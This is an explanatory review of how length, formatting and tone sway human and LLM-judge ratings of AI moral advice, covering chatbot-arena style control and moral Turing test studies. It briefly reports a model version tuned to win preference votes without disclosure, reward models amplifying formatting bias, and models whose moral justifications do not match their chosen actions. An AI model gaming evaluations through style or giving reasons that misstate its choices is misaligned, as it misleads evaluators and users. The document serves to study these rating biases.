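# Length, fluency and confidence in human ratings of AI moral advice

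## What does it mean for style to confound a rating of moral advice?

Researchers mostly evaluate the moral advice of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking people to rate it. A rater reads a dilemma and one or more answers, usually without knowing who or what wrote them, and scores each answer or picks the better one. AI answers have often done well in such studies, but they also tend to be longer and smoother than the human answers beside them. A high rating may therefore reflect the moral thinking in an answer, the writing, or both. Statisticians call this problem confounding. Style confounds a rating when it affects the rating and varies along with the quality of the moral thinking, so that researchers cannot tell how much each contributed.

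In an invented case, a woman's brother borrowed a large sum from their mother, who now has dementia. The family is about to meet to plan the mother's care, and the brother asks his sister not to mention the loan. Should she keep quiet? One answer is two sentences long: "No, she should tell the others. They cannot plan the care without knowing what money there is." Another answer takes three polished paragraphs. It first sympathizes with the sister's painful position, then explains that the family needs an accurate picture of the mother's finances before it can plan her care, and finally gently recommends telling the others. Both answers give the same verdict, reason and facts.

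If most raters prefer the three paragraphs, they are responding to the writing, because the moral content is the same in both answers. Real answers seldom have the same moral content, so it is harder to tell why raters prefer one of them.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) paired ten short moral judgements by undergraduates with ten by GPT-4, then the most powerful OpenAI model behind ChatGPT. One pair concerns a man who robs a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money. Both texts call the act wrong. The student argues that the robber hurt an innocent man and had bad intentions from the start. GPT-4's text cites the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and adds that the robbery perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm. The right to autonomy may be a further reason, or it may be the student's point in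 more polished language. A rater could prefer GPT-4's version because of the reasoning or the wording, and the vote alone doesn't show which.

### Who rates moral advice, and why

Contested moral questions have no answer key. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the model's judgements with a reference standard, such as the labels of paid crowd workers or the opinions of experts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar doubt that such a standard can serve as truth. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, and that different ways of combining their opinions give different results. Nearly all of the 27 papers that scored the quality of a model's reasoning relied on human readers to do it.

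Relying on a single authority does not help much. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program trained by a medical ethicist who marked the right response to each case in a series. The program could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it approximated one person's opinions. Medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles, and whole ethical frameworks.

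Moral advice has no answer key, so ratings use people's approval instead. The hope is that what people approve of after one reading roughly matches what they would endorse on reflection, with more time, more facts and the best case for the other side. That hope is reasonable, but a quick vote does not test whether the two match.

The raters differ between studies. Aharoni and his co-authors used 286 American adults. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, recruited 100 lay people online, 69 MBA students, and a small panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded. Their raters judged advice on dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Some saw one piece of advice at a time and scored it from 1 to 7. Others saw two answers and picked the better one, which is called a pairwise comparison. The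 win rate of an answer or a source is the share of these comparisons it wins.

An AI passes the comparative moral Turing test if blinded judges rate its moral answers at least as highly as human ones. The test directly measures the judges' approval of the answers, although its name makes it sound like a test of moral ability.

### Substance and style

The substance of an answer is its verdict, its reasons and the facts it relies on. The verdict alone is not enough, because two people can both condemn a lie, one because it hurt somebody and the other because it broke a promise. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) separates agreement on the verdict from agreement on the moral grounds, for which annotators choose among ten principles such as harm, truthfulness and gratitude. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning more finely, into spotting the morally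 relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing those against one another, and recommending something that fits the weighing. An answer can be strong at one of these and weak at another, and a familiar failure is to list many considerations without weighing them.

Style is how an answer expresses its substance. It includes length, formatting, grammar, vocabulary, warmth and how certain the wording sounds. Length is the easiest to measure, in words, characters or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes). But a longer answer may give more reasons or only repeat the same ones.

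Fluency is how well-formed a text is. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) measures it with an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares answers in place of a person. The judge's instructions define a fluent response as grammatical, coherent and natural to read, and tell it to ignore content and accuracy. Psychologists use "processing fluency" to mean how easy a text feels to read. The two usually go together, but a grammatical paragraph of dense philosophy can be hard to read.

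Expressed confidence is how certain the wording sounds, whether or not that certainty is justified. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) includes the writer's apparent confidence among 29 things that readers rated, because it is known to affect persuasion. Hedging is wording that signals doubt or qualifies a verdict, such as "it depends" or "reasonable people disagree".

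It can also be hard to tell whether a hedge is style or substance. "You should probably tell them" and "you should tell them" may be the same advice in different tones, but "you should tell them unless your mother asked you not to" is different advice. Aharoni and his co-authors concede that style and content can be hard to separate even in principle, because people infer meaning from word choice.

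### Two questions about the same votes

Researchers put two different questions to the same votes, and style has a different role in each.

If the question is why raters prefer AI answers, style is a path by which the source affects the rating, because the model writes long, smooth answers and raters like them. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and his co-authors, makes this kind of claim in its title. The influence of style is not an error here. A company that wants to know whether customers will accept a chatbot's advice needs to measure the whole effect, including the part due to style, and so does an official who worries that people will follow such advice too readily.

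The same chain becomes a confound when somebody wants to know whether the winning advice is morally better, because it can make advice win even when its verdict, reasons and facts are no better.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine two models in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. One is accurate and terse, and the other is less accurate but writes long, flowery, well-formatted replies. They think the question of which is better has no one-dimensional answer. What counts as a confounder depends on what the researcher set out to measure, and they grant that it is partly a matter of interpretation.

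Whether people prefer the AI's advice and whether that advice is wiser are separate questions. Even if style explains why the AI's answer wins, people still prefer it, but their preference doesn't show that the advice is wiser.

### The Bradley-Terry model with a style term

To turn pairwise votes into one strength score per source, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The chance that one source beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

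P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Here d is A's score minus B's, and exp is the exponential function. When d is zero, each side has a 50% chance. As d grows, A's chance approaches 100%. Only the differences between scores affect these chances, so the scores have no natural zero and researchers have to pick one. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes all the scores sum to zero.

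Li and his co-authors added style to this model in order to analyse votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. With a single style feature the formula becomes:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b·s)))

Here d is A's lead in substance, which is negative if A is behind, and s is A's lead in style, measured in a fixed unit such as a hundred extra words. The letter b is the raters' taste for style, which is zero if they don't care about it and negative if they prefer short answers.

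In an invented example, answer A is slightly worse in substance (d = −0.2) but one unit ahead in style (s = 1), and raters' preference for style is b = 0.5. Then d + b·s = 0.3, so A wins 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)), or about 57% of the votes, despite being the worse answer. If the two answers were equal in style, s would be 0 and A would win 1 / (1 + exp(0.2)), or about 45%. Any style lead above 0.4 gives A a majority, because 0.5 × 0.4 exactly cancels the deficit of 0.2.

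Chatbot leaderboards usually report the same quantities in points. In *RSI Arena* (2026), whose main rating adjusts for style, a 100-point lead means that a model should win 64% of votes when the answers do not differ in style. On that scale, answer A is about 35 points behind before style is counted, and its style adds about 87 points.

A taste of 0.5, which means one unit of style raises the odds of winning by 65%, is somewhat high. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied votes on Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government, and their overall estimates for length and for each kind of formatting are all much smaller. But longer answers also tend to have more bold text and more lists, so one answer can have several small advantages at once. A 57% win rate is also realistic. GPT-4 happened to win the same share of choices against the newspaper's ethicist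 in the pairwise task of Meincke and his co-authors, who had shown the model a sample of the ethicist's writing to keep the styles alike.

A researcher cannot calculate d from the 57% alone. If the AI answer is one unit ahead in style in every pair, the votes determine only the sum d + b. Each row below fits the votes equally well.

| Substance gap (d) | Taste for style (b) | Win rate when s = 1 | Win rate with equal style |
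|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 57% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 57% | 52% |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 57% | 45% |
| −0.7 | 1.0 | 57% | 33% |

In the top row, the AI gives better advice and its prose makes no difference. In the bottom row, the AI would lose two-thirds of the votes if the human wrote as well as it does.

Separating d from b requires pairs in which the style gap varies. Chatbot arenas have many such pairs. Zilinskas and his co-authors, for example, fitted their formatting model to 137,113 votes on 116 models. Moral studies are much smaller. Aharoni and his co-authors had ten pairs. They capped GPT-4's answers at 600 characters, but these were still longer on average than the students' answers, at 405 characters against 324. The gap varied because some of the students' answers were long and some were short, but ten pairs that also differ in reasons and vocabulary give very little information about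 b.

Style control is any statistical or experimental step that removes the effect of style from a rating. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) summarizes it as asking what people would prefer if every answer had the same style. In the formula, this means estimating b and then setting s to zero.

The remaining d still includes the effect of any style that nobody measured, such as warmth. The style term can also include real quality. Li et al. give the example of an answer with its reasoning written out step by step, which makes it longer and may well make it better. Adjusting for length then removes some of that quality from the score, a mistake called over-control. Zilinskas et al. warn against reading their adjusted scores as pure skill, and say that only an experiment that varies the presentation and keeps the content fixed can separate bias from quality. Even a perfect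 estimate of d would measure how much raters like the substance, not whether it is right.

### Why the error is harder to see in ethics

Suppose the question had been 17 × 24. A well-formatted answer of 418 might win some votes, but anyone can check that the product is 408. Because the correct answer is known before anyone votes, a researcher can measure the raters' preference for style fairly directly by counting how often they choose a polished wrong answer over a correct one.

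Nobody can settle the sister's dilemma that way. A rater who was swayed by good prose has the same experience as one who recognised good advice, and no later calculation will correct the mistake. But Snoswell and his co-authors exempt extreme cases from their doubts about moral truth, and most raters would presumably notice that an eloquent defence of the gunpoint robbery was wrong. The problem is with pairs in which both answers are reasonable and one is slightly better, because d is then small and a slight advantage in style can outweigh it.

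Moral reasons are also given in words, so the signs of good reasoning are easy to imitate. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined explanations by 13 language models and found that they overwhelmingly used the language of the highest stages of moral development, regardless of model size or prompt wording. Some models gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and attributes it to alignment training, but acknowledges that it infers this cause from correlations.

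One remedy is to have experts write down in advance what a good answer should contain. *MoReBench* (2025), a set of moral dilemmas for testing language models, did this with 53 specialists in moral philosophy. Zhu and Lazar later judged that 44% of the scoring criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. When they rewrote the criteria to follow the rule, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average, even though the models' answers were the same.

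## How much do length, formatting and tone sway votes on chatbot answers?

The largest collections of votes on AI answers come from chatbot arenas, where visitors can ask whatever they like. Most of their questions aren't about ethics, but there are enough votes and enough variety in the style of the answers to estimate how much style affects voting. Voters on every site tend to favour longer and more heavily formatted answers, and on the one site where tone was measured, they also favour warmth. The feature that matters most differs between sites, and nearly all of the estimates come from observational data rather than experiments.

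### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Li and colleagues published their adjustment for Chatbot Arena in August 2024 on the blog of LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site. They counted the tokens, headers, bold passages and lists in each answer. The last three are written in Markdown, which uses typed symbols that chat sites display as formatting.

For each feature, Li and his co-authors divided the difference between the two answers by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give a ratio of about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33, even though both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Dividing by the sum reflects the idea that readers notice proportions. They are unlikely to notice 20 extra tokens in a long answer, but the same addition can double the length of a very short one. The researchers then rescaled the ratios so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure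 of how widely the ratios vary across pairs of answers on the site.

The last step is the Bradley-Terry model with a style term. The single product b·s becomes a sum of four products, one for each feature, and a regression estimates all the models' scores and all four tastes together. The style-controlled leaderboard ranks the models by the scores that remain. Li and his co-authors fitted the model three times, with these results for the voters' tastes:

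| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Length affects votes far more than any other factor here. The estimated preference for lists is sizeable when the regression omits length, but it shrinks by almost three-quarters when length is included. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so leaving length out means that some of its effect is counted as an effect of lists.

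A coefficient of 0.249 means that if two answers come from equally strong models and have the same formatting, the one that is a standard deviation longer should win 1 / (1 + exp(−0.249)), or 56%, of the votes. That is a lead of about 43 points on the usual leaderboard scale. For lists, the same calculation gives less than 51%.

Converting this to a difference in words requires the standard deviation, which Li and his co-authors do not report. If it is one third, which is the value of the ratio when one answer is twice as long as the other, doubling an answer's length would raise its win rate from 50% to 56%. If it is only 0.2, doubling would raise the win rate to 60%. The benefit has a ceiling because the ratio cannot exceed 1. With a standard deviation of one third, even an enormously longer answer could not get past 68% on length alone.

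An edge of six to ten percentage points will not make a bad answer beat a good one, but it can easily decide a close contest. GPT-4's win rate against the *New York Times* ethicist, for example, was 57%, only seven points above an even split.

The adjustment changed the ranks of some well-known models considerably. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that had ranked surprisingly high, fell from 6th to 11th. Grok-2-mini, from Elon Musk's company xAI, fell from 6th to 18th. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and its older Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places. On the site's harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for first, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th.

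A small coefficient can still affect a particular model's rank. Claude 3 Opus rose only to 14th when Li and his co-authors controlled for length alone, but to 8th when they controlled for Markdown alone. Voters cared much less about formatting than about length, but Opus probably used so little formatting compared with its rivals that even this small preference lowered its rank.

Li and his co-authors call the analysis observational. The longer answers came from different models and may have been better in ways the four counts don't measure. The 56% figure therefore reflects an association with extra length on this site, and padding an answer could have a smaller effect.

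### Emojis and tone

In 2025 the site, now called Arena, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Its analysts had noticed that newer chatbots sounded more expressive, and wondered whether this helped them in the rankings. They counted emojis and had one of Google's models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort the tone of each chatbot's replies into five classes from "very negative" to "very positive". They instructed Gemini to ignore the topic and the user's mood and to judge only how the chatbot sounded.

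Very positive replies, which the instructions define as enthusiastic and highly encouraging, beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies, defined as "calm, factual, straightforward, objective", lost to every tone except negative. Positive tone was still strongly associated with winning when the regression left out length and formatting, but that check cannot rule out that better models also write more cheerful replies.

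In the table of tones, very negative replies surprisingly beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some visitors asking a chatbot to insult them for fun, then voting for the one that does it well. The right tone depends on the request, so an average over all requests is a poor guide to any particular kind.

When the regression included tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The site's operators complained that Meta had customized this version of Llama "to optimize for human preference" without making that clear (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

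Style control has since spread. In July 2026 Arena published both a raw and a style-controlled ranking of text models. The French arena, Compar:IA, applies the adjustment by default.

### What waiting time does to a vote

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that collects votes differently. Scale, a company that supplies data for training AI, runs a chat application in which people choose which model to talk to. Occasionally the application shows them two answers, one from the model they have been using and the other from a competitor. They can prefer either answer, or call both good or both bad.

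Longer answers again won more often. An answer that was 2,000 tokens (around 1,500 English words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, and the rest were ties. These figures are not adjusted for which model wrote the answer. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the site, and if people also liked them for other reasons, those reasons account for some of the 67%.

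When Scale adjusted for length, Markdown and loading time together, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat moved into 1st. OpenAI's o3, which often answered in plain text, rose from 9th to 5th when Scale adjusted for formatting alone, but ranked 9th again with all three adjustments.

Loading time may also have swayed votes, even though it isn't part of an answer. Users watched both answers appear side by side and tended to prefer the slower one. Scale suggests that people don't enjoy waiting but take a long wait as a sign of deeper thought. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French arena's data, raises the opposite possibility, that quick answers seem more fluent and reliable, which would put slow ones at a disadvantage. Neither explanation has been properly tested, and Scale admits that something it did not measure could explain the preference.

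### A different order of importance in France

Length does not dominate votes on Compar:IA, which suggests that people don't simply want longer answers from a chatbot. When Zilinskas and colleagues put 13 style features into one regression, a standard deviation of extra length went with only 8% higher odds of winning, which would take an even contest from 50% to 52%. Bold text went with 11% higher odds. Varied vocabulary had the largest positive association, with 17% higher odds, or a win rate of about 54%. They measured variety within a moving window of 50 tokens so that long answers would not score lower just for repeating common words.

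The disagreement with Li and his co-authors arises partly because the two teams measured length differently. Zilinskas and his co-authors used the difference in tokens, while Li's team used the proportional difference, so a standard deviation means something different in each analysis. The models and years also differ. By 2026 the median answer on Compar:IA was 691 tokens long. Extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning among answers shorter than that, which is a win rate of 59%, but only 6% higher odds among longer ones. People seem to want more when an answer is short, and to care much less about extra length once it fills about a page.

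Bold text also mattered less as conversations went on. In a regression that included only formatting, an extra standard deviation of bold went with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, and 7% higher odds when they voted after two or more. Bold may help voters find the main points at first, and they may rely on it less once they have seen how each model behaves. But users decide whether to continue, so those who voted later may have differed from the others from the start. *compar:IA* warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting.

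Style control can drastically reorder a leaderboard. On the live Compar:IA site in July 2026, turning it on moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and a Mistral model from 2nd to 28th. Readers who already believed GPT-5.3 was the better model would find the adjusted ranking more sensible, but their belief is not evidence that the ranking is more accurate.

Zilinskas and his co-authors compared the rankings with tests of ability that do not depend on anyone's taste. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and was available for 38 models. Its correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 with the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 with the fully adjusted ranking. On all seven such tests, the ranking adjusted for formatting agreed with measured ability slightly less than the raw one did. The differences are within the margin of error,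 so they do not show that style control makes a ranking worse, but there is also no sign here that it makes a ranking better at identifying capable models.

### Experiments on style

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested LLM judges on pairs of answers that differed only in style. For each feature, such as bold text or lists, they made 200 pairs by taking answers that contained it and removing it to create a second version. They then asked several models which version was better. A judge with no preference for or against the feature would choose each version half the time.

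When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, the version with bold text won 89.5% of comparisons, the version with emojis 87% and the version with a list 76%, counting each tie as half a win. No preference would have given 50%. The versions were otherwise identical, so formatting must have caused these preferences.

No people judged the edited pairs, so the 89.5% does not measure how bold text affects human readers. For human preferences, Zhang and his co-authors relied on nearly 50,000 ordinary votes from Chatbot Arena. Winning answers there averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers, and bold text in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. These gaps are modest next to those for GPT-4. When it was the judge in AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, 43% of winning answers had bold text, compared with 17% of losing ones. They conclude that GPT-4 usually has the stronger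 bias and that people do not share its preference for emojis and links. The comparison is rough because the two sets of votes concerned different answers.

In *Style over Substance*, which first circulated in 2023 and appeared at a conference in 2025, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and LLM judges to rate deliberately flawed answers. Some answers contained factual errors, while others were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The answers with factual errors got better ratings than the others, which is plainly the wrong order for a factual question. This is the most direct evidence in this group of studies that style can outweigh substance.

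To fix this, they asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language instead of one overall verdict. This improved the LLM judges' ratings considerably, especially on accuracy, but made no significant difference to the crowd workers'. A likely explanation is that a separate accuracy rating only helps judges who know the facts or look them up. Others still have to guess, and may well base their guess on how the answer reads.

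Zhang and his co-authors found a similar pattern in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and obedience to instructions separately. The preferred answers there differed less in format from the rest. The researchers also tested a reward model, a program that learns to predict which answers people or other judges will prefer. This one scores several such qualities, and it showed almost no preference for lists, choosing them 50.5% of the time. But it chose bold text 98% of the time, so separate scores evidently do not remove every bias.

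Developers use reward models to train chatbots, so raters' preference for formatting can carry over into chatbots' answers. Zhang and his co-authors began with a reward model that picked lists 51% of the time. After they added examples favouring lists, equal to 0.7% of the training data, the figure rose to 77.5%. Chatbots they trained with such models then used even more of the favoured formatting. This is one plausible reason for the formatting of the AI answers used in studies of moral advice.

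### Preferences that nobody thought to measure

These studies can detect only the preferences that researchers chose to test. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used sparse autoencoders, which break a computer's numerical summary of a text into separate features that a person can describe. They then checked which features predicted the choices in seven datasets, and a small number accounted for most of the signal. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which analysed six datasets with a similar method, needed only five to ten features. The method extracts features such as the use of several paragraphs with headers.

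Movva and colleagues report that Reddit users preferred informality and jokes, while the annotators behind two research datasets, HH-RLHF and PRISM, disliked them. So there may be no general human taste in chatbot prose that researchers could estimate once and subtract from every set of ratings.

They also found that visitors to Chatbot Arena tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. This finding is more relevant to moral advice than the findings on formatting. When a chatbot declines to help somebody take revenge on a former partner, the refusal is a moral judgement, and these voters would tend to reject it. Controlling for length and formatting would not remove this preference, and should not, because the voters are responding to substance. But their votes are a poor guide to whether the refusal was right.

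### From chatbot questions to moral ones

A coefficient from an arena is an average over whatever prompts users happened to submit. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the share of coding questions and hard prompts grew substantially after April 2025, while the share of creative writing shrank. On Scale's site, 12% of prompts were about coding, and most were ordinary conversation. Neither Scale's topic categories nor those that Zilinskas and his co-authors list for Compar:IA include ethics.

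The effect of formatting also depends on the task. On Compar:IA, answers with more code blocks did better when users asked for code and worse when they asked for a piece of writing. People can test code by running it but have no such check for moral advice, which is a reason to expect style to count for more there. But headers and bullet points might seem cold in a reply about a mother with dementia, and so lose votes.

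In the French votes, the association between bold text and winning was strongest for politics and government, where one standard deviation more bold went with 64% higher odds of winning, followed by law and justice at 44%. For education it was 15%. In a separate split by type of task, it was 39% for requests for advice, where headers, lists and emojis made almost no difference. Politics, law and advice are the closest the arena has to moral advice, and they are near the top of the range. These results are only hints, because the groups are small, with only 2,618 votes on advice, and the program that sorted prompts by task used keywords that nobody had validated on this data.

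Length may matter more in the moral studies than the arena averages suggest. In the study by Aharoni and his co-authors, GPT-4's moral judgements and the students' were both far shorter than the median answer on Compar:IA, in the range where extra length was most strongly associated with winning. But the proportional gap between their average lengths was small. Li and his co-authors' formula puts it at about 0.11, a third of the value for a doubling, which would give GPT-4 only 52% or 53% of the votes. If arena voters' preference for length carries over to moral judgements, it can explain only a narrow win in that study.

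Arena votes are least useful for judging the effect of grammar, because both answers come from chatbots and nearly all modern chatbots write correct sentences. Zilinskas and his co-authors found that readability scores added little to their predictions, and they did not measure fluency. We can infer hardly anything from their results about how people would compare a chatbot's error-free answer with a hurried undergraduate's, which may have spelling mistakes. Wu and Aji provide a better comparison because they included ungrammatical answers, which lost to factually wrong ones.

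People voting in an arena typically ask their own question and know what they wanted from the answer, whereas raters in a moral study usually read somebody else's dilemma, have no personal stake in it, and vote after one reading. That resembles the single exchanges on Compar:IA, where bold text had its strongest association with winning. We can't tell from arena data whether such raters also lean more on length and warmth. Testing that would require people to judge moral answers written in more than one style.

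## What did raters prefer when they compared AI and human moral answers?

Raters have mostly preferred an AI's moral answers to those from undergraduates, professional ethicists and strangers in a live chat. GPT-4 led the undergraduates modestly, and a newer model led the strangers by a large margin. None of the studies matched the AI and human answers in style.

### The moral Turing test

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden computer, and the computer passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen and two co-authors proposed a moral Turing test, which restricts the conversation to morality. It is appealing because researchers can test a machine without first settling which ethical standard is right.

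Talking about morality is different from acting morally, so Allen and his co-authors also described a version based on conduct. The judge would read pairs of descriptions of real actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. But a machine that consistently behaved better than people would be easy to recognise, and would therefore fail. They so proposed the comparative moral Turing test, which asks the judge whether one of the two is less moral than the other. The machine passes unless the judge picks it.

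A program that does no worse than the average person could still be a poor moral adviser. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, points out that Allen and his co-authors acknowledged that people often act immorally, and in ways we might not accept from a machine.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that every version of the moral Turing test assesses only what is said. Someone can correctly say that X was right to help Y without ever helping anyone, and a description of an action does not show that anyone would perform it. This is a serious objection to calling a machine a moral agent because it passed, but it matters less for advice, which consists of words.

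The recent studies use a form of the comparative test in which writing style can have more influence. Allen's judges would have compared descriptions of actions, which somebody could have written in the same neutral prose for both sides. Participants in the recent studies read the AI's and the people's own words, so any difference in the writing can affect the verdict.

### GPT-4 against undergraduates

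To their knowledge, Aharoni and colleagues were the first to run the moral Turing test and its comparative form systematically. Five of their ten scenarios described harmful acts, such as shooting a dog or hitting a pizza boy, and the other five described acts that only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course and GPT-4 to explain in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong.

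Two trained raters then picked the best of the students' passages. They required at least 150 characters and at least one moral reason, and scored each passage on how much they agreed with it and how good it seemed overall. The researchers kept GPT-4's first answer to each scenario, so the selection favoured the humans.

The 286 American adults saw each pair side by side, without names, and answered ten questions about it, such as which writer was more intelligent. They could also choose "no preference". When the researchers asked afterwards who had written the passages, only seven people guessed a non-human source, and more than half thought the writers were undergraduates.

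For each question, a participant's score falls by one for each pair in which they chose GPT-4 and rises by one for each in which they chose the student. A score of −10 means they chose GPT-4 in all ten pairs, and 0 means they chose both equally often. The last column of the table converts the average scores into win rates, counting each "no preference" as half a win.

| Question | Average score | GPT-4's win rate |
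|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | −2.96 | 65% |
| More rational | −2.40 | 62% |
| Agree with more | −2.10 | 61% |
| More trustworthy | −1.54 | 58% |
| More virtuous | −1.17 | 56% |
| More fair | −1.12 | 56% |
| Better person | −1.08 | 55% |
| More compassionate | 0.01 | 50% |

The researchers also found no reliable difference in how emotional or biased the passages seemed. The median participant's average score across all ten questions was −1.40, which corresponds to a 57% win rate.

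GPT-4 clearly passed the comparative test, which requires only a tie. But it was only six points above an even split on the question about virtue, which is the closest to the one Allen and his co-authors wanted to ask. Its widest leads were on intelligence and rationality, which are forms of competence.

Style could produce this pattern. GPT-4's passage on the gunpoint robbery uses phrases such as "personal autonomy". Many readers would take formal vocabulary and well-built sentences as signs of an educated writer, but they have less reason to take them as signs of a good person. If raters were responding mainly to style, we would expect the biggest gaps on intelligence and rationality, and smaller ones on virtue.

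However, better reasoning would produce the same pattern, because a passage that gives more reasons, or connects them more clearly, deserves a higher mark for rationality. The small gap on virtue also isn't good evidence that raters ignored style when they judged moral qualities. A stranger's virtue is hard to judge from one paragraph about a robbery, and many participants may have chosen "no preference". An average near zero can result from those answers or from evenly split votes.

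Arena voters tended to favour a warm tone, but these raters did not find GPT-4 any more compassionate than the students, so probably few of them preferred its answers for their warmth. Aharoni and his co-authors compare GPT-4 to psychopaths, who are said to "know the words but not the music", because it did well on rationality and not on compassion. The comparison is strained, since the students did no better on compassion.

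GPT-4's lead was also larger for harmful acts than for breaches of convention. The researchers suggest that its justifications for the harmful acts may have been more impartial and nuanced than the students'. The larger lead is some evidence that raters responded to substance, because a preference for GPT-4's prose should have helped it about equally in both groups if its style and the students' stayed the same. But each group had only five pairs, so a few clumsy student passages about harmful acts could also explain the difference.

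### How much could length and grammar explain?

GPT-4's first attempts were much longer than the students' passages, and Aharoni and his co-authors worried that this would bias the ratings. Even with the 600-character cap, GPT-4's passages were 25% longer on average, at 405 characters against 324. Their lengths also varied less, from 331 to 467 characters, compared with 192 to 560 for the students' passages. The researchers varied the line spacing to make the difference in length less visible.

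The arena figures predict a win rate of 52% or 53% for a gap of this size. That would account for between a third and a half of GPT-4's lead on virtue, but at most a fifth of its lead on intelligence. The comparison is rough because arena voters choose the better answer overall and do not rate the writer's character.

Bad grammar probably explains little of the raters' preference, because the researchers corrected mistakes in both sets of passages, using Grammarly and their own judgement. They also deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", which opened almost every GPT-4 answer. The remaining differences in style were mainly vocabulary, sentence structure, organisation and the extra quarter in length.

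Participants noticed some of these differences. In the second half of the study, the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Four out of five participants were right more than half the time. Success ranged from 58% for a scenario about setting a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. When asked how the passages had differed, 70% ticked word choice, 70% length, 48% how rational the explanation was and 40% the variety of reasons. By then they knew that a chatbot was involved, so they may have been looking for differences they expected. People can also notice that a passage is longer without liking it more.

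Aharoni and his co-authors had expected participants to do no better than chance at telling GPT-4's answers from human ones. They suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's answers by their high quality, the problem that led Allen and his co-authors to propose the comparative test. But participants could also recognise the answers by a distinctive style, even if they were no better than the human ones.

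The study has many raters but few passages. The raters' preference for GPT-4 is far too consistent to be chance, so another 286 Americans would very likely prefer the same passages. It is much less certain that GPT-4 would beat the students by the same margin on ten other scenarios, or with ten other answers to the same scenarios.

### GPT-4o against a professional ethicist

A few sentences written by an undergraduate are a weak standard for moral advice. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) used a stronger one in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, comparing AI advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes *The Ethicist*, the *New York Times* advice column.

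In a first, easier comparison, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by other participants and by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4. They rated the model's explanations as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them more often, but the differences were small.

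In the second study, 900 participants rated advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest GPT model at the time, on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

This result is harder to attribute to bad writing by the human. Appiah is a professional writer, and newspaper editors edit his column before it appears. Fifty dilemmas are also a much better sample of moral problems than ten, and readers' letters are closer to what people might ask a chatbot than the question of whether armed robbery is wrong.

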